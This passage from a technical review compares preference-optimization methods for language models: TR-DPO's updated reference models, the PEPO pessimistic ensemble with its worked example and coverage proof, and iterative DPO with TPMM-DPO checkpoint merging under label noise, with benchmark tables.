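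The gains were larger for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on pairs it had generated itself, the rates were 40.3%, 43.5% and 42.8%. These differences are probably somewhat too large, because Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper and reported the TR-DPO settings that did best on this same benchmark. Arena-Hard provides a partial check. The first model's win rate there rose from 15.9% with DPO to 21.3% with soft updates and 20.2% with hard ones.

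Updating the reference model adds only 3% to 4% to the training time. But the model has to stay in memory, because its log-probabilities change with each update and the software can't compute them once in advance.

### PEPO's ensemble

PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) deals with unreliable preferences by requiring several models to agree. The method of Barla and colleagues splits the pairs into $L$ equal parts with no overlap and trains a separate adapter on each part. The loss for a pair is

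$$-\log\sigma(\text{margin}+\lambda)$$

A positive $\lambda$ slightly reduces the margin a member needs to fit a preference. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.1 for every pair, and changing it made little difference. Most of the protection comes from how PEPO combines the members when it writes an answer. For each response, it takes the lowest probability that any member gives, then rescales these minimums to add up to 1.

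Suppose there are two members and three possible responses. (The full method also puts the members on a common scale, which this example leaves out.)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Member 2 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Minimum of the two | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| PEPO | 73% | 18% | 9% |

Neither member ranks A first, but PEPO chooses it almost three quarters of the time because both give it a fair probability. Member 1 may favour B because of one mislabelled pair in its part of the data. Member 2 was not trained on that pair, so the mistake has little effect on the result. Averaging the two members would have left B with almost a third of the probability.

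PEPO can't fix errors that all its members share, because taking the minimum only removes errors on which they differ. If chosen responses are usually longer across the whole dataset, they are usually longer in each part too, so every member learns to write long responses. The members also start from the same SFT model, so they may shift probability towards the same bad responses when similar responses share parameters.

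To draw a whole response from PEPO's distribution, a program can sample a response from one member, then accept it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it divided by the sampled member's probability. If the sample from member 1 is B, the program accepts it with probability 10/55, or 18%. Overall, it accepts 55% of samples, the sum of the minimums, so it needs 1.8 attempts on average. The acceptance rate drops quickly when responses are long and the members disagree.

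The practical version therefore takes the minimum for each next token, which is stricter than taking it over full responses. Suppose one member gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.9. Each member gives the full response a probability of 0.18, but the product of the token minimums is only 0.04 before rescaling.

### PEPO's results and costs

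Barla and colleagues compared this token-level version with DPO on UltraFeedback, using Llama 3.1 8B and two 7B models, Zephyr and Mistral. With three ensemble members for Llama and two for the 7B models, PEPO's win rate against the initial model rose and then stayed roughly level, while DPO's later dropped. Adding more members for Zephyr or Mistral lowered the win rate because each member had less data. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. PEPO also did well on Yi-34B.

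These curves follow a model over time, which makes them better evidence about a late decline than scores from finished runs. But they count training in epochs, and with three members, each PEPO adapter takes a third as many steps per epoch as the DPO model. If the decline depends on steps, PEPO's curve would stay level for longer even if combining the members had no effect. Training one adapter on a third of the data for the same number of epochs would separate the two explanations. All the experiments used a single random seed, and the win rates have no correction for length.

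A much smaller experiment tested the case PEPO was designed for, where the pairs don't come from the reference model. Of three possible responses, the best made up 93% of the data, but the reference model gave it a probability of only 0.025%. χPO treated the high estimated reward of this response as unreliable and chose a worse one. DPO also failed, because the data contained too little information about the other two responses. With enough data, PEPO found the best response.

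Training an ensemble doesn't have to take longer than training one model. With four members on four GPUs, an epoch took 0.90 hours instead of 3.61. The members share the frozen model, so each extra one adds only the memory for its adapter. The main drawback is that every member has to compute probabilities for every token during generation.

Sampling whole responses takes much more computing time. As training went on, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and the program kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Answering and judging the 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version. Barla and colleagues also tried a milder rule, which replaces the minimum of the members' probabilities with their average minus a tenth of their standard deviation. This rule accepted about 80% of proposals and took around four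 hours. It had the best win rate of the versions they compared, though the token-level version came close.

PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights. It can serve as the last stage of training, but a later stage, such as reinforcement learning, would have no ordinary checkpoint to start from.

### How far does the proof reach?

PEPO has the same kind of coverage guarantee as χPO, but it holds even if nobody knows which models wrote the responses. The proof applies to a tabular setting, in which there are finitely many prompts and responses and training can set the probability of each response separately. The number of members it requires is

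$$L=\left\lceil\tfrac72\,\log\frac{|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible responses and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. With one prompt, three responses and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 19 members. With 60,000 prompts and the 10¹⁴¹ possible responses of 30 tokens, it gives more than 2,300, which would leave each member about 26 pairs. In practice, two or three members were enough, so the experiments succeeded under conditions that the theorem doesn't cover.

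The theoretical version also sets $\lambda$ separately for each comparison, according to how often it appears in the data, and spreads repeated comparisons evenly over the ensemble members. In UltraFeedback most pairs appear once, so only one member is trained on each of them. Barla and colleagues prove that the token-level version is at least as cautious as the original, but extra caution can also mean rejecting good responses, and the proof doesn't bound the resulting loss in quality. They name an extension beyond the tabular setting as the most important open problem.

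### Fresh pairs and merged checkpoints

Fresh pairs address the gap between the responses in the dataset and those the model writes. If a bad kind of response gains probability, the model will soon produce it, and a judge can mark it as rejected in the next round. This requires generating and judging new responses throughout training, and the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Fu and Xue tested this with the 3B Llama model that declined in its third round. Each round was one epoch on about 12,000 prompts from HH. The current model then wrote new responses, a 13B reward model ranked them, and the latest model became the next reference. They repeated the experiment with different shares of the labels flipped at random. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The last two columns show TPMM-DPO, their method for merging checkpoints, which is identical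 to iterative DPO in the first round.

| Labels flipped | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

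Without flipped labels, iterative DPO improved in every round, so neither the extra training nor the moving reference was harmful in itself. With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate dropped by 1.8 points in the third round, little more than the standard error of a win rate on 1,000 prompts. Larger drops on two other measures make this one more credible. The win rate on prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own answers fell from 28.7% to 23.4%.

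The experiment also allows a rough comparison between fresh and old pairs. sDPO divides an existing dataset into parts and trains on them in turn, using the latest model as the reference each time. It reached 61.8%, about the same as the best round of iterative DPO with 10% of labels flipped. Fresh pairs therefore had no visible advantage at that noise level. This doesn't settle whether they help, because the two methods may have trained for different numbers of steps. A fair comparison of old and fresh pairs would use the same starting model, judge, number of training steps and schedule for updating the reference.

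TPMM-DPO changes only the reference. Instead of the latest model, it uses a weighted average of the weights of all the models so far:

$$\theta^{*}=\sum_t a_t\,\theta^{(t)}$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ are the weights after round $t$, and the coefficients $a_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts only the coefficients, so that the merged model favours chosen responses over rejected ones. An extra term discourages relying on a single model. Without it, the coefficients tended to concentrate on one checkpoint, and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

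Merging keeps earlier models in the reference, so one bad round has less influence on the next. This pulls the reference back towards the starting model, whereas TR-DPO moves it away. The findings are compatible because Fu and Xue compared merging with a reference that is replaced by the latest model after every round, while Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with one that never changes. Merging wasn't enough to make training work when half or more of the labels were wrong. With 70% flipped, the win rate still fell in every round, though more slowly.

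Much of the gain at 10% noise may come from simpler measures. An equal-weight average of the earlier models reached 63.7% in the third round, and robust DPO, which corrects the loss for wrong labels, reached 65.9%. On the UltraFeedback prompts, TPMM-DPO reached 58.7% and robust DPO 57.9%, a difference too small to distinguish the two on 1,000 prompts.
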